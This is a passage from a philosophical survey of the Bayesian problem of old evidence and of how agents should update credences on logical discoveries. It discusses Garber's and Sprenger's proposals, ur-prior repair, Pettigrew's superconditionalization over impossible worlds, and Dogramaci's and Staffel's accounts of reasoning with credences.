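Wagner, in *Old Evidence and New Explanation III*, rebuilt this work around Bayes factors and a uniformity principle, which in effect requires that the same learning be represented by the same Bayes factors, whatever credences the agent starts from. He also allowed a hypothesis to bear on a countable, possibly infinite, family of pieces of evidence, and concluded that no approach of Garber's type can reproduce the results. Garber can match any result in a single case by choosing ε, but this does not work in general,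 so reparation is not just a roundabout way of conditionalizing on H ⊢ E.

### Credences without the evidence

Le Verrier announced the anomaly twenty years before Einstein was born, so Einstein's ur-prior has to consist of credences he would have had without that evidence, rather than credences he once held. Howson had already used such credences in the 1980s to defend a classical Bayesian answer to Glymour. *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Sprenger 2015) recounts that Howson subtracted E from the agent's background knowledge and asked how much her odds on H would change if she now came to know E.

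This is easy in statistics. If H gives the bias of a coin and E is a record of tosses, H itself determines how probable the record was. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) denies on similar grounds that Bayesians have a problem of old evidence. In its example, someone who knows that a blood test came back positive still uses the test's 5% false-positive rate, and concludes that the patient has the disease with probability 0.17.

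In other cases it is harder to say what the agent would have thought without E. She cannot just delete E, because other things she knows may entail it. For example, an astronomer who sets aside Mercury's advance must also decide what to do about the records from which Le Verrier calculated it. If her confidence in E grew gradually, she may have no earlier moment to return to. Eells added, in a passage that Eva and Hartmann quote, that she might never have thought of H without E. In some cases knowing E saved her life, so without it she would have no credences at all.

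Howson later gave up these counterfactual credences for objective Bayesianism, which treats a probability as the degree to which one statement makes another plausible, regardless of what anyone knows. Mercury's motion has probability 1 given general relativity, which entails it, and was extremely unlikely given the only rival theory. The likelihood ratio is therefore enormous, and even a vague prior for general relativity yields strong confirmation. Howson presents this as the way a "fully equipped Bayesian robot" might reason when told that general relativity entails the motion. But on his theory the probability of E given H is 1 whenever H entails E, so the robot would not need to be told. The calculation gives the credences that a successful repair should reach, but it doesn't show how someone who starts with a mistaken likelihood should correct it.

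Sprenger combines counterfactual credences with Garber's new sentence. He imagines a scientist who understands the theory but reasons imperfectly and does not know the full observational record. With R for "H entails E", he assumes that this scientist's credences meet three conditions:

1. Cr(E | H & R) = 1.
2. Cr(E | not-H & R) = Cr(E | not-H & not-R), and this value is above 0.
3. Cr(E | H & not-R) is less than the odds on R given H divided by the odds on R given not-H.

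Sprenger illustrates condition 2 with Steven, who had to cancel a ski trip and remarks that if he were going, he would buy a new winter jacket. Since we know that Steven isn't going, the remark should not change our credence that he will buy one. From the three conditions, Sprenger proves that Cr(H | E & R) > Cr(H | E), so learning the entailment raises the credence in H even after E is taken into account.

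Given conditions 1 and 2, condition 3 is algebraically equivalent to this conclusion, which is awkward for Sprenger because he accused Earman of begging the question. Still, condition 3 is much easier to assess than Earman's. If the imagined scientist thinks R equally likely whether or not H is true, the condition requires only that E be less than certain when H is true but does not entail E. This modest demand weakens Kinney's complaint that Sprenger needs true hypotheses to explain more than false ones. The condition also shows how Garber's ε could arise. H and R may start out independent, but E is more probable on "H & R" than on "H & not-R", so once the scientist conditionalizes on E, H and R tend to become positively correlated.

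Eva and Hartmann point out that the four premises of Hartmann and Fitelson's theorem allow an agent to lose confidence in H on learning that H explains E and its best competitor does not. For example, suppose her credence in H is 0.9 if both theories explain E, 0.5 if only H does, and 0.4 otherwise. All four premises hold. But if she is fairly sure that both theories explain E, her credence in H starts well above 0.5 and drops to 0.5 when she learns that only H does. Their own proposal, that H gains support as it comes to seem the only way to explain E, fits the odds formula above. We can represent the change as a fall in ur′(E | not-H), and if that value halves, the odds on H double. An agent can therefore gain confidence in H by finding that its rivals fail as well as by finding that H succeeds. In 1915 the failures of Newtonian astronomers were already well known, and Einstein's derivation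 showed that H succeeded.

### Rigidity

Conditionalization rests on an assumption that philosophers call rigidity. When an agent learns E, her credences conditional on E stay as they were:

new Cr(X | E) = old Cr(X | E), for every X.

If E also becomes certain, new Cr(X) equals new Cr(X | E), and therefore old Cr(X | E), which is conditionalization. Jeffrey had pointed out in 1983 that conditionalization is the right rule exactly when the agent fully believes E and the relevance of E to every other proposition has not changed.

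Discovering an entailment seems to break rigidity, the requirement that credences conditional on the evidence stay fixed. When E is already certain, Cr(H | E) equals Cr(H), so if Einstein's credence in his theory rose, his credence in the theory given Mercury's orbit rose too. Revising the ur-prior is not rigid either, because it changes the credence in E given H. Jeffrey conditionalization allows evidence to shift a credence in a proposition without making the proposition certain, but it still requires credences conditional on each item in some list of alternatives to stay fixed, and neither "E or not-E" nor "H or not-H" meets this requirement. The agent could list all four combinations of H and E, but she would then have to supply all four new credences herself, and the rule would not help her work out her credence in H. Garber can reply that the relevant proposition is H ⊢ E, and that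 credences conditional on it do stay fixed.

In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues that rigidity fails even for ordinary observations. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and we learn that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads. Conditionalization raises our credence in three heads from 1/8 to 1/6. Yablo accepts 1/6 if a sign merely announces that Al's and Betty's coins did not both land tails. But if we see one of those two coins land heads, without knowing whose it is, while the other is still in the air, Yablo argues that the credence should be 1/4.

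Yablo's rule, active conditioning, averages over what the learning event O may have revealed about how E is true:

new Cr(H) = the sum, over each m, of new Cr(O reveals m and no more) × old Cr(H | O reveals m and no more).

Under Yablo's rule, logically equivalent statements can have different effects. A doctor reports that your ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken", which is equivalent to "sprained". If you gave a break probability 1/2, independent of a sprain, conditionalization leaves that probability unchanged. Yablo's rule raises it to 3/4 if you think the doctor is equally likely to have found only the sprain or both injuries.

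A Bayesian will answer that we should conditionalize on everything we saw and heard, not just on E. Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with this, but doubts that anyone already has credences conditional on such detailed descriptions. The physicist raised the same doubt about Garber's rule. Yablo's cases therefore give some reason to think that a change in credence can be reasonable even if it violates rigidity. But active conditioning treats the old credences in H given each m as correct, and someone who proves a theorem may have to revise those credences. Active conditioning also uses ordinary possible worlds, in which every entailment already holds.

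### Choosing the repair

Reparation has a more serious difficulty than the breach of rigidity. In step 2 the agent changes her ur-prior because she has learned a logical fact, and that is the kind of change we wanted a rule for. The entailment requires her to empty one cell of the ur-prior, but does not say where the credence in that cell should go. Garber had found the same gap in Good's rule. Here are two ways to fill it, where a, b, c and d are the original credences:

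| | Ur-prior | Strike out and rescale | Transfer to "H & E" |
|---|---|---|---|
| H & E | a | a/(1 − b) | a + b |
| H & not-E | b | 0 | 0 |
| not-H & E | c | c/(1 − b) | c |
| not-H & not-E | d | d/(1 − b) | d |
| Credence in H once E is applied | a/(a + c) | a/(a + c) | (a + b)/(a + b + c) |

If the agent strikes out the cell where H is true and E is false, then rescales the rest, the discovery doesn't change her credence in H given E. Her ur-prior credence in H falls by just enough to cancel the added support H gets from entailing E. If she instead transfers that cell's credence to the cell where both are true, her credence in H given E rises. With a = 0.05 for H and E, b = 0.15 for H without E, and c = 0.1 for E without H, it is 2/3 after a transfer and 1/3 after rescaling.

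If nobody had yet measured Mercury's orbit, learning that general relativity predicts a particular orbit would hardly be a reason to doubt the theory, which favours the transfer. But more consequences mean more chances to be wrong, as Eells noted, and an agent who had counted "H is true and E is false" among the ways for H to be true now has fewer of them, which favours striking out cases. The choice seems to depend on where her credence in H came from. If it rested on the theory's simplicity, or on principles unrelated to Mercury, she can reasonably keep it. If she reached it by adding up cases, she should strike out the ones that have turned out to be impossible. In Jeffrey's acupuncture example, where the entailment counts against the theory, even striking out cases leaves the credence in H too high.

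A principle of minimal change could guide the repair. Wenmackers and Romeijn, in *New theory about old evidence*, offer one for the related case in which an agent thinks of a new theory. Their agent reserves some credence for a catch-all hypothesis, that the truth lies outside the theories she has considered. When she thinks of a new theory, she separates it from the catch-all and keeps the ratios among her credences in the old theories. An analogous rule for entailments would preserve the ratio of c to d, but both repairs in the table already preserve it and still give H different credences.

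Climenhaga holds that the probabilities in such reasoning are mind-independent degrees to which one proposition supports another, not degrees of belief. On this view the ur-prior is an estimate of those degrees, and a repair is good if it makes the estimate more accurate. The agent then has a standard to aim at, and does not have to ask what she would have believed in a world without E. But from the derivation she learns only that H supports E to degree 1. She still has to judge how well everything else she knows supports H.

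She could instead give H ⊢ E its own credence in the ur-prior, as Sprenger's scientist does, and conditionalize on it there. This determines how she revises the ur-prior, but only by applying Garber's rule at an earlier stage, so the physicist's difficulty arises again.

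## Conditionalizing over logically impossible worlds

One way around the physicist's difficulty is to count among the possibilities the situations that she stops taking seriously when she notices the entailment. Those situations are logically impossible, so the list of possibilities must be longer than logic allows. Hacking showed how to lengthen it in his 1967 paper, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, and Pettigrew has based an updating rule on his approach.

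### Personally possible worlds

Hacking counts a proposition as personally possible for someone if she does not know that it is false. She may know p and know that if p then q, but still not know q because she has never drawn the inference. In that case "not q" remains personally possible for her.

Pettigrew applies the idea to worlds and drops the reference to knowledge. A world is personally possible for an agent if she has not yet ruled it out by experience or thought. Seeing a goat in front of her rules out the worlds where no goat is there, and completing a truth table for Peirce's law rules out the worlds where that law is false. Pettigrew takes no view on what impossible worlds are made of, and requires only that each world make everything the agent has a credence in either true or false. We can therefore think of a world as a row of Ts and Fs.

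In the betting argument for logical omniscience, a choice is irrational if some alternative is better in every world, and Pettigrew asks which worlds should count. If only the actual world did, anyone whose choice turned out badly would be irrational. Suppose instead that we count every way things could really have been. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so it would be irrational to pay anything for a ticket that wins only if Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker and Ture was not, since the ticket is worthless in all these worlds. Yet someone who doesn't know that he changed his name is not irrational to pay a little for it. Pettigrew thinks the same of someone who bets on a false statement of arithmetic that she has not had time to refute. In his view, her choice is irrational only if some alternative is better in every world that she herself has not ruled out.

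The betting argument supports a weaker norm, Personal Probabilism, when personally possible worlds replace the logically possible ones. A proposition has the value 1 in a world where it is true and 0 in a world where it is false. Personal Probabilism requires an agent's credences to be a weighted average of these values across her personally possible worlds, with the same weights for every proposition. If they are not, she will accept a set of bets that loses money in all those worlds, and some other set of credences is closer to the truth in all of them.

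In Pettigrew's example, an agent has credences in just three sentences, A, B and C. C is the disjunction "A or B", but she hasn't noticed.

| World | A | B | C | Left once she learns that C is "A or B"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | yes |
| 2 | T | T | F | no |
| 3 | T | F | T | yes |
| 4 | T | F | F | no |
| 5 | F | T | T | yes |
| 6 | F | T | F | no |
| 7 | F | F | T | no |
| 8 | F | F | F | yes |

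While all eight worlds are open, she may have any credences she likes, even 0.9 in A and 0.2 in C. After she learns what C is, her credence in C must be at least as high as her credence in either A or B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If she later learns that A and B cannot both be true, she also rules out world 1, and her credence in C must equal that sum.

### Two ways of learning

An agent can rule out worlds by learning that a proposition she already had a credence in is true. For example, a logic student with credence 0.6 in an instance of Peirce's law may hear from her tutor that it is a tautology. Pettigrew agrees with Garber that she should update by conditionalization in this case.

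An agent can also rule out worlds directly, without having had a credence in what she learns. When the agent in the example notices that C is "A or B", she rules out worlds 2, 4, 6 and 7. None of her three sentences is true in exactly the four remaining worlds, so she has no sentence to conditionalize on.

Pettigrew argues that a theory of logical learning needs both kinds. Direct elimination cannot account for Einstein's change of mind because he already gave no credence to the world where H is true and E is false. Good's rule failed for the same reason. An entailment is also a stronger claim than "it is not the case that H is true and E false". To explain why Einstein's credence rose, Pettigrew follows Garber and gives the agent a credence in "H entails E".

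But someone could have credences in H, E and "H entails E" without yet understanding the word "entails". To understand it, she must rule out the world where H is true, H entails E, and E is false. Garber's condition (K\*) requires this. We could give her a further sentence that is false only in that world, but she would then have to learn how the new sentence relates to its parts, which raises the same problem. At some point she has to grasp a logical connection that she had no credence in.

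### Superconditionalization

Coherence at each moment does not settle how an agent should revise her credences when she rules out worlds directly. Hacking pointed out that it does not even establish ordinary conditionalization. The betting argument for conditional credences uses bets on H that are called off if E is false. The agent makes all these bets at one time, before she knows whether E is true. If she then learns E and adopts quite different credences, she is still coherent at each moment. Bayesians need the further premise that her new credence in H will equal her old credence in H given E, which Hacking called the dynamic assumption.

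David Lewis later found a betting argument for conditionalization that considers what an agent plans to do in response to each thing she might learn. Pettigrew adapts it. Divide the personally possible worlds into non-overlapping sets E₁, …, Eₖ, one for each discovery she might make. Her plan assigns a new set of credences to each discovery. Superconditionalization requires that we can find a weight for every world, with no weight negative and a total of 1, such that

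1. her old credence in any proposition X is the total weight of the worlds where X is true;
2. her planned credence in X on learning Eᵢ is the weight of the worlds in Eᵢ where X is true, divided by the weight of all the worlds in Eᵢ (if that is above 0).

She need not have thought of these weights herself.

For example, suppose she already knows that C is "A or B", which leaves worlds 1, 3, 5 and 8. She is about to find out whether A and B are both true. Her credences and her plan are as follows.

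| | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old credences | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| If A and B are both true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| If they are not both true | 1/10 | 3/5 | 7/10 |

The plan satisfies the rule with weights of 2/12 on world 1, 1/12 on world 3, 6/12 on world 5 and 3/12 on world 8. Her old credence in A is the total weight of worlds 1 and 3, which is 3/12. If she learns that A and B are not both true, she rules out world 1, and the remaining worlds have a total weight of 10/12. A is true only in world 3 among these, so her new credence in A is (1/12)/(10/12) = 1/10. Her other credences work out in the same way.

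These are the only weights that fit. Adding her credences in A and B counts World 1 twice, so that world must have weight 1/4 + 2/3 − 3/4 = 2/12, and the remaining weights follow. Her old credences therefore determine the whole plan, as if she had had a credence in "A and B" and conditionalized.

### What the theorems establish

Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in C and plans to raise it to 3/4 whatever she discovers, which violates superconditionalization. A bookmaker who knows her plan gives her 51 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if C is true. After her discovery, he sells her an identical ticket for 74 cents. The tickets cancel out, so she loses 23 cents whether or not C is true. Pettigrew proves that an agent is open to this kind of loss in every personally possible world if and only if her plan violates superconditionalization.

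His other theorem concerns accuracy rather than money. One measure of a credence's inaccuracy is the square of its distance from the truth. For the agent who goes from 1/2 to 3/4, the inaccuracies of the old and new credences add up to about 0.31 if C is true and 0.81 if it is false. If she had held a credence of 5/8 throughout, the totals would have been about 0.28 and 0.78, which are lower in both cases. Pettigrew shows, for a wide class of measures of inaccuracy, that an agent's plan violates the rule exactly when some alternative to her credences and plan has a lower total inaccuracy in every personally possible world.

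Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's better-known argument for conditionalization does not extend to direct elimination. They show that an agent who compares plans by her own present credences will expect conditionalization to be the most accurate. To calculate this, she needs a credence in each world, or at least in each discovery combined with each proposition. The agent who has credences only in A, B and C has no credence in world 3, and none in the set of worlds that would remain if she learned what C is. Peter M. Brown's argument that conditionalization leads to the best expected decisions does not apply for the same reason. The two theorems above avoid the difficulty because they compare outcomes world by world, without using the probability of each world.

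They do assume that she has a plan, and the physicist had none for a discovery she did not expect. Pettigrew means his norm to cover dispositions as well as plans, and she may well have been disposed to react in a particular way. But if she knew nothing about that disposition, it is less obvious that she is irrational because a bookmaker who did know about it could have profited.

### How little the rule may fix

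In the worked example, the agent knew how her three sentences were related. Suppose instead that she doesn't, that all eight worlds are open, and that her credence in each of A, B and C is 1/2. She then learns that C is "A or B". Each of these weightings agrees with her old credences:

| Weights on the eight worlds | New credence in A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 on world 1, 1/2 on world 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
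| 1/8 on every world | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1/4 on each of worlds 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/2 on world 3, 1/2 on world 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Her credence in C may end up anywhere from 1/2 to 1. To derive the lower bound, let x be the weight of world 7, where only C is true and which she rules out. The surviving worlds where C is true then weigh 1/2 − x. The only surviving world where C is false is world 8. A is false in both world 7 and world 8, and the worlds where A is false weigh 1/2 altogether, so world 8 weighs at most 1/2 − x, which is no more than the surviving worlds where C is true. Her credence in A may end up anywhere from 0 to 1.

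The second row, which may look like the natural answer, treats A, B and C as independent, but her old credences leave open whether she did. Garber's rule had a similar gap, since coherence alone does not determine ε. But Garber's agent has a definite ε because she has credences in combinations such as "H is true and H entails E". An agent with credences in only three sentences has nothing that plays the role of ε.

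Superconditionalization does constrain how her planned responses fit together. If she plans to raise her credence in C on one discovery, she must plan to lower it on another, unless she gives the first discovery no weight. But this requirement does not determine how confident of C she should be once she notices that C is "A or B".

### When a change could be conditionalization at all

Given a change in credences, we can also ask whether it could have come from conditionalizing on something. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) answers this for agents who have a credence in each of their worlds, building on a theorem that Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell published in 1982. For a single change with finitely many worlds, the only condition is that every world with positive credence after the change also had positive credence before it.

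For a plan with several possible outcomes, Huttegger proves a stronger condition. Let P be the old credences and P₁, …, Pₙ the possible new ones. The plan can be represented as conditionalization if and only if there are weights B₁, …, Bₙ, none negative and adding up to 1, such that for every world w

P(w) = B₁P₁(w) + … + BₙPₙ(w).

The old credences P must be a weighted average of the possible new ones, P₁, …, Pₙ, with weights B₁, …, Bₙ. This condition is also sufficient. We can split each world w into n copies and give the i-th copy probability BᵢPᵢ(w). The probabilities of the copies then add up to P(w), and conditionalizing on "this is an i-th copy" yields Pᵢ. In Pettigrew's example, the old credences (1/4, 2/3, 3/4) are 1/6 of (1, 1, 1) plus 5/6 of (1/10, 3/5, 7/10).

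The condition for a single change seems to conflict with the lower limit of 1/2 in the other example. If the agent had given world 8 some credence, she could end with credence 0 in C and still count as having conditionalized on something. The limit depends on treating the eight worlds as the finest distinctions available. One reason to draw finer distinctions is that discoveries described using only these worlds can overlap. If C were not the disjunction of A and B, for example, it might be their conjunction, "A and B", and neither discovery would rule out worlds 1 and 8. Pettigrew's theorems require discoveries that do not overlap, and Huttegger notes that agents who conditionalize on overlapping evidence can expose themselves to sure losses.

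To keep the discoveries apart, we have to divide the worlds further, according to what C is. Pettigrew's framework allows this, since two worlds can agree about A, B and C. But now consider these weights:

- 0.1 on a world where C is "A or B" and all three sentences are false;
- 0.5 on a world where C is "A and B" and all three are true;
- 0.4 on a world where C is "A and B" and all three are false.

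Her old credence in each sentence is again 1/2, but when she learns that C is "A or B", all three credences drop to 0. So with the finer worlds, the rule permits any coherent credences in the three sentences after the discovery.

Huttegger regards the averaging condition as necessary for rational learning but not sufficient, because the "copies" need not correspond to anything the agent could learn. One of his examples is an agent who will end up with one of two sets of credences and, whichever it is, will be 90% confident that she has the other. Her current credences meet the condition if they are an average of the two sets. The condition can also be met by someone who ignores mathematics. Suppose she has credence 0.5 in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and plans to toss a fair coin and move to 0.9 if it lands heads and 0.1 if it lands tails.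 These average to 0.5, so her plan can be represented as conditionalization, even though she learns nothing about the conjecture from the toss.

### Are the norms empty?

Dogramaci raises the more radical worry that norms of this kind never require anything of anyone. He targets Robbie Williams's view, which replaces logical possibilities with doxastic ones, the ways things might be according to the agent. Imagine a student who follows a proof of the completeness theorem for propositional logic, is certain of its premises, and still withholds certainty from the conclusion. She can say that for her the theorem might be false, and then she has broken no rule. Or suppose someone has credence 1/2 that it will rain tomorrow, 1/2 that it will snow, and 3/4 that it will rain or snow. If he thinks it cannot do both, he has broken the addition rule. But we could always say that he thinks it might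 do both. Dogramaci holds that this will always be the better description, since it has no drawbacks and spares us from calling anyone irrational.

Pettigrew replies that this is a quantifier shift. Even if, for every statement, somebody has not ruled out that it is false, it does not follow that nobody is required to be certain of anything. Pettigrew has proved (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p) many times in his logic classes, so he has ruled out every world where it is false and is required to be certain of it.

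That answers part of the charge, but Dogramaci also argues that we can interpret any individual as having acceptable credences, whatever they are, by attributing enough possibilities to her. Pettigrew replies that ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate processes, even though the first normally causes the second. Someone might complete a proof, and so rule out every world where its conclusion is false, but through some malfunction end up with credence 0.5 in the conclusion. She would then have violated the norm, whatever she said about what might be the case.

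This works only if there is a fact, independent of her credences, about which worlds she has ruled out. Dogramaci himself suggested that defenders of such views look for independent constraints. Pettigrew sketches one, on which an agent rules out a world when a reliable process, such as a careful deduction, leaves her with a set of worlds that does not contain it. He does not commit to this account, and leaves the question open as part of what Bayesians call the input problem. An account of this kind would answer the charge of emptiness in principle, but the details are missing. Hacking is less exposed to the charge because he defined personal possibility by what the agent knows. Dogramaci starts from Hacking's version in developing his own rules.

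### Ruling out worlds without noticing

Another objection is that the original problem returns in a new form. We can fail to realize that a tautology is true in every logically possible world, so perhaps we can also fail to realize that a statement is true in every personally possible world. Pettigrew denies this, because the agent's own thinking ruled out the other worlds.

But she may have ruled them out in stages. Suppose a mathematician proves on Monday that T is true if S is true, and on Thursday that T is true if S is false. Each of her worlds makes S either true or false. If on Monday she ruled out the worlds where S is true and T is false, and on Thursday those where both are false, she has no worlds left where T is false. Personal Probabilism then requires her to be certain of T, even if she has not yet put the two results together.

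Pettigrew could reply that Monday's proof removes only the worlds where the sentence "if S then T" is false. That would leave an impossible world in which "if S then T" and S are true but T is false, and she would remove it only when she inferred T. This reply preserves his answer, but it makes the theory depend heavily on an account of which worlds each piece of reasoning removes.

Schwarz takes people's failures to combine things they already know as a reason to distrust impossible worlds altogether. For example, a poor chess player might make a move that allows checkmate in two. Someone could explain to him that the bishop can move to a certain square, that he must then reply in one of two ways, and that both replies lose, but he would already know all of this. Schwarz asks which impossible situation the player gave credence to when he thought his move was safe. It doesn't seem to be one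 where the bishop could not move, or one where its move was no threat. Schwarz concludes that the player was not ignorant but failed to access what he knew.

Pettigrew does not need to describe the situation in such detail. His worlds only have to assign truth values to the statements that the player has credences in, so one of them can make "my move is safe" true along with all the correct statements about the bishop. The second half of the objection is harder to meet, because the model treats the explanation as new information, like news that an opponent has moved, and does not explain why it is harder to combine eight known facts than two.

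### What ordinary reasoners can infer

Hacking put no logical restrictions on what can be personally possible. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, call the resulting principles "extremely weak" because an agent can satisfy them while missing even the most trivial entailment. Hacking expected betting to supply some discipline, since a bookmaker who knows no more logic than the agent could still exploit her more careless mistakes. Eells objected that such a bookmaker can exploit an incoherence only if the agent is aware of it herself, so she counts as rational as long as she doesn't notice her incoherence.

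Skipper and Bjerring show that one obvious remedy, admitting only impossible worlds that respect simple inferences such as the step from "A and B" to A, brings back logical omniscience. If A entails B, some derivation leads from A to B by simple steps. In a world where A is true and B is not, the first line of that derivation is true and the last is not, so the world breaks a simple inference at some step. A world that respects every simple inference therefore respects every complicated one as well.

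Skipper and Bjerring conclude that an agent's logical competence lies in the inferences she can go on to make, and they model it with a number n, the number of inference steps she can perform. Reasoning replaces each of her impossible worlds with an expanded world that has the same probability. Everything true in the original world stays true in the expanded one, and statements that follow within n steps may become true as well. They prove that if B follows from A in at most n steps and her credence in A is x, she can reach a credence of at least x in B by some piece of n-step reasoning. For example, someone who can perform one step and is 70% confident of rain can become at least 70% confident of "rain or snow". She may be unable to complete an inference that takes more steps, even if each step is easy.

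Pettigrew regards this model as a complement to his own, because it describes how an agent reaches a logical discovery, while superconditionalization governs how she responds to it. But the two models treat worlds differently. Suppose her credence in H is 0.2, and 0.15 of that belongs to impossible worlds where H is true and E is not, although H entails E. If she eliminates those worlds, her credence in H falls to 0.05/0.85, or about 0.06. If she expands them by adding E, it stays at 0.2. The agent who repaired her ur-prior had the same two options, since she could strike out the impossible cases or transfer their credence. Expansion never removes anything, so a world that made "not E" true ends up with both E and "not E", and keeps its probability. A combined theory would need a rule for when an agent should expand a world and when she should discard it.

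The n-step model describes what an agent can infer, but not what she should infer. To address the second question, Pettigrew follows a suggestion of Hacking's and uses I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information. Suppose a student has credence 0.8 that a certain formula is a tautology, and somebody offers her an even bet of $10 on it. If she accepts at once, she expects to gain 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $10 = $6. If she first draws up the truth table and bets only if the formula passes, she expects to gain 0.8 × $10 = $8. So she ought to check if she values the time and effort it takes at less than $2. On this view, a logic teacher who doubts one of de Morgan's laws is irrational because he could check it with almost no effort, while a beginner with the same doubt may not be. An agent who could reason without any time or effort ought to be logically omniscient. She would not have to know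 every empirical fact, since observation would still take time and effort.

The argument is weaker when the agent would learn by eliminating worlds directly. Her credences then fit many weightings, and Pettigrew says that she is obliged to investigate only if, on every one of them, the expected gain exceeds the disutility of investigating. Recall the agent with credence 1/2 in each of A, B and C. On the weighting that divides all the weight between worlds 1 and 8, learning that C is "A or B" would change none of her credences, so its expected value is zero. If examining how C is built up takes any effort, Pettigrew's criterion does not oblige her to do it.

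### Keeping the ordinary worlds

In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) return to Savage's challenge of how someone can learn just by thinking or computing. They identify two existing kinds of reply. One relaxes the requirement that an agent with credences in some propositions must also have credences in all their logical combinations. Pettigrew's agent, who has credences only in A, B and C, doesn't meet this requirement. The other is Good's fiction of the "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who holds back some of what is known so that the statistician can reason coherently about the rest, but this means not using all the available evidence.

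Seidenfeld and colleagues propose instead to accept that people who are uncertain about mathematics are incoherent by the usual standard, and to measure how incoherent they are. Their measure compares the agent's guaranteed loss to a bookmaker with the size of the bets. If an agent has credence 1/10 in each possible value of the 53rd decimal digit of π, a bookmaker who has computed the digit can pay her just over 10 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar. He gains about 90 cents for each dollar at stake. Once she has calculated the digit and become certain of it, he gains nothing.

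This approach needs no impossible worlds and, unlike the standard theory, can describe her calculation as an improvement. It is less useful as a guide to updating. Before she calculates, she can tell that a bookmaker could take 90 cents from her whichever digit is correct, but she can't tell which of her ten credences to raise. In the Mercury case, many credences in general relativity are coherent once Einstein knows that the theory entails the perihelion's advance, so eliminating his incoherence does not determine which of them he should adopt.

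## Reasoning as a change of credence without new evidence

Someone who works out a digit of π improves her credences without observing anything new about the world. Good called a probability that can change through thought alone an "evolving" probability, and later a "dynamic" one. One of his examples was chess. The rules and the position settle whether White can force a win, so by the usual axioms the probability that White can do so is already 0 or 1. But a player who has looked two moves ahead might put it at 0.6, and after five more minutes of thought at 0.9. A chess program likewise revises its score for a position as it searches more deeply, and Good suggested reading such scores as estimates of an evolving probability.

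Good kept the usual axioms but applied them only to logical relations that someone has already established. Two equivalent statements may differ in probability until somebody proves them equivalent, and must have the same probability afterwards. He had such probabilities in mind for the rule that Garber criticized, which sets Cr(E | H) to 1 once someone discovers that H entails E. The chess player can use the axioms to check whether her credences fit together before and after her five minutes of thought, but she needs rules of reasoning to determine how she should get from 0.6 to 0.9.

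### Reasoning from one credence to another

Staffel (2012), in *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*, defines reasoning as forming or revising attitudes on the basis of other attitudes, and argues that people can reason both from credences and to them. In one example, Franz believes that his next boss will be Hinz, Kunz or Waltraud, and evidently thinks the three equally likely. He also believes that Hinz and Kunz would promote him at once and that Waltraud wouldn't, so he forms a credence of 2/3 that he will soon be promoted. In a passage that Dogramaci quotes, Staffel observes that much reasoning with credences involves no new evidence. The reasoner combines the credences she already has according to the rules of probability, and conditionalization is irrelevant.

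Franz has learned nothing that he could conditionalize on. He sensibly put his beliefs together and only then came to have credence 2/3, though a Bayesian might say that a coherent Franz would have had it all along. Conditionalization does not describe this reasoning, and neither does coherence, which is a property of the credences he ends up with.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in his 1986 book *Change in View* that people cannot reason with credences. He held that people can reason only with explicit attitudes, which the mind stores in a form it can use directly. Someone with two siblings believes only implicitly that she doesn't have 12,546 of them, and must infer this before she can use it in reasoning. Harman thought that credences were implicit too. He suggested that when someone is more confident of p than of q, her belief in p may just be harder to give up than her belief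 in q.

Staffel accepts that only explicit attitudes can take part in reasoning but denies that credences are implicit. A racegoer can have credence 0.5 that a certain horse will win without believing either that it will win or that it will lose, so her credence cannot be the strength of an outright belief. Staffel also cites an experiment by Parsons and Osherson (2001), who found different patterns of brain activity when people judged whether an argument was valid and when they judged whether its conclusion was likely. This is weaker support, because it suggests that the two tasks differ but not that people judge likelihood by reasoning from one credence to another.

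### Having support and reasoning well

Dogramaci also thinks that Bayesians lack a theory of reasoning, and traces this to their ignoring the difference between having good support for a credence and basing the credence on that support. A person can have good support for a credence that she does not hold, or that she holds for a bad reason. Suppose someone has read a sound study showing that coffee is good for you, but disregards it and is confident that coffee is healthy only because she wants it to be. Her confidence may be exactly as high as the study warrants and still be irrational. Epistemologists say that she has propositional justification, because the study supports her credence, but lacks doxastic justification, because she hasn't based her credence on the study.

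The axioms of arithmetic entail Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares. Dogramaci is willing to say that anyone who accepts the axioms has support for the theorem. But to believe it rationally, they or someone they trust must reach it by small steps instead of jumping to it from the axioms. Dogramaci proposes, similarly, that a credence is rational if and only if, and because, any reasoning that led to it followed the correct rules. Someone who followed those rules tirelessly and without error would end up with coherent credences, but rationality doesn't require anyone to reason that far.

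This changes what the arguments for coherence can establish. Dogramaci accepts that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate, but he denies that accuracy is the same as rationality. Someone who was certain of Fermat's Last Theorem without knowing of any proof would have had a perfectly accurate but irrational credence.

His proposal also offers another way to forbid arbitrary changes of credence by an agent who has learned nothing. Bayesians forbade them by treating learning nothing as learning a logical truth. On his proposal, a credence that rests on a whim is irrational even if it fits the agent's other credences, because a whim is not good reasoning.

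### Three rules and a digit of π

Dogramaci looks for the rules by starting from the axioms of probability and asking what reasoning would bring someone into line with them. He proposes these, among others:

- **R1.** If you know p (or, in the version he slightly prefers, grasp a proof of p), you may adopt credence 1 in p on that basis.
- **R2-a.** If you know that p and q exclude each other, and you have rational credences x in p and y in q, you may on that basis adopt credence x + y in "p or q".
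- **R2-b.** If you know that p and q exclude each other, and you have a rational credence z in "p or q", you may on that basis revise your credences in p and q so that they add up to z.

Each rule gives a permission, which strong enough reasons on the other side can defeat.

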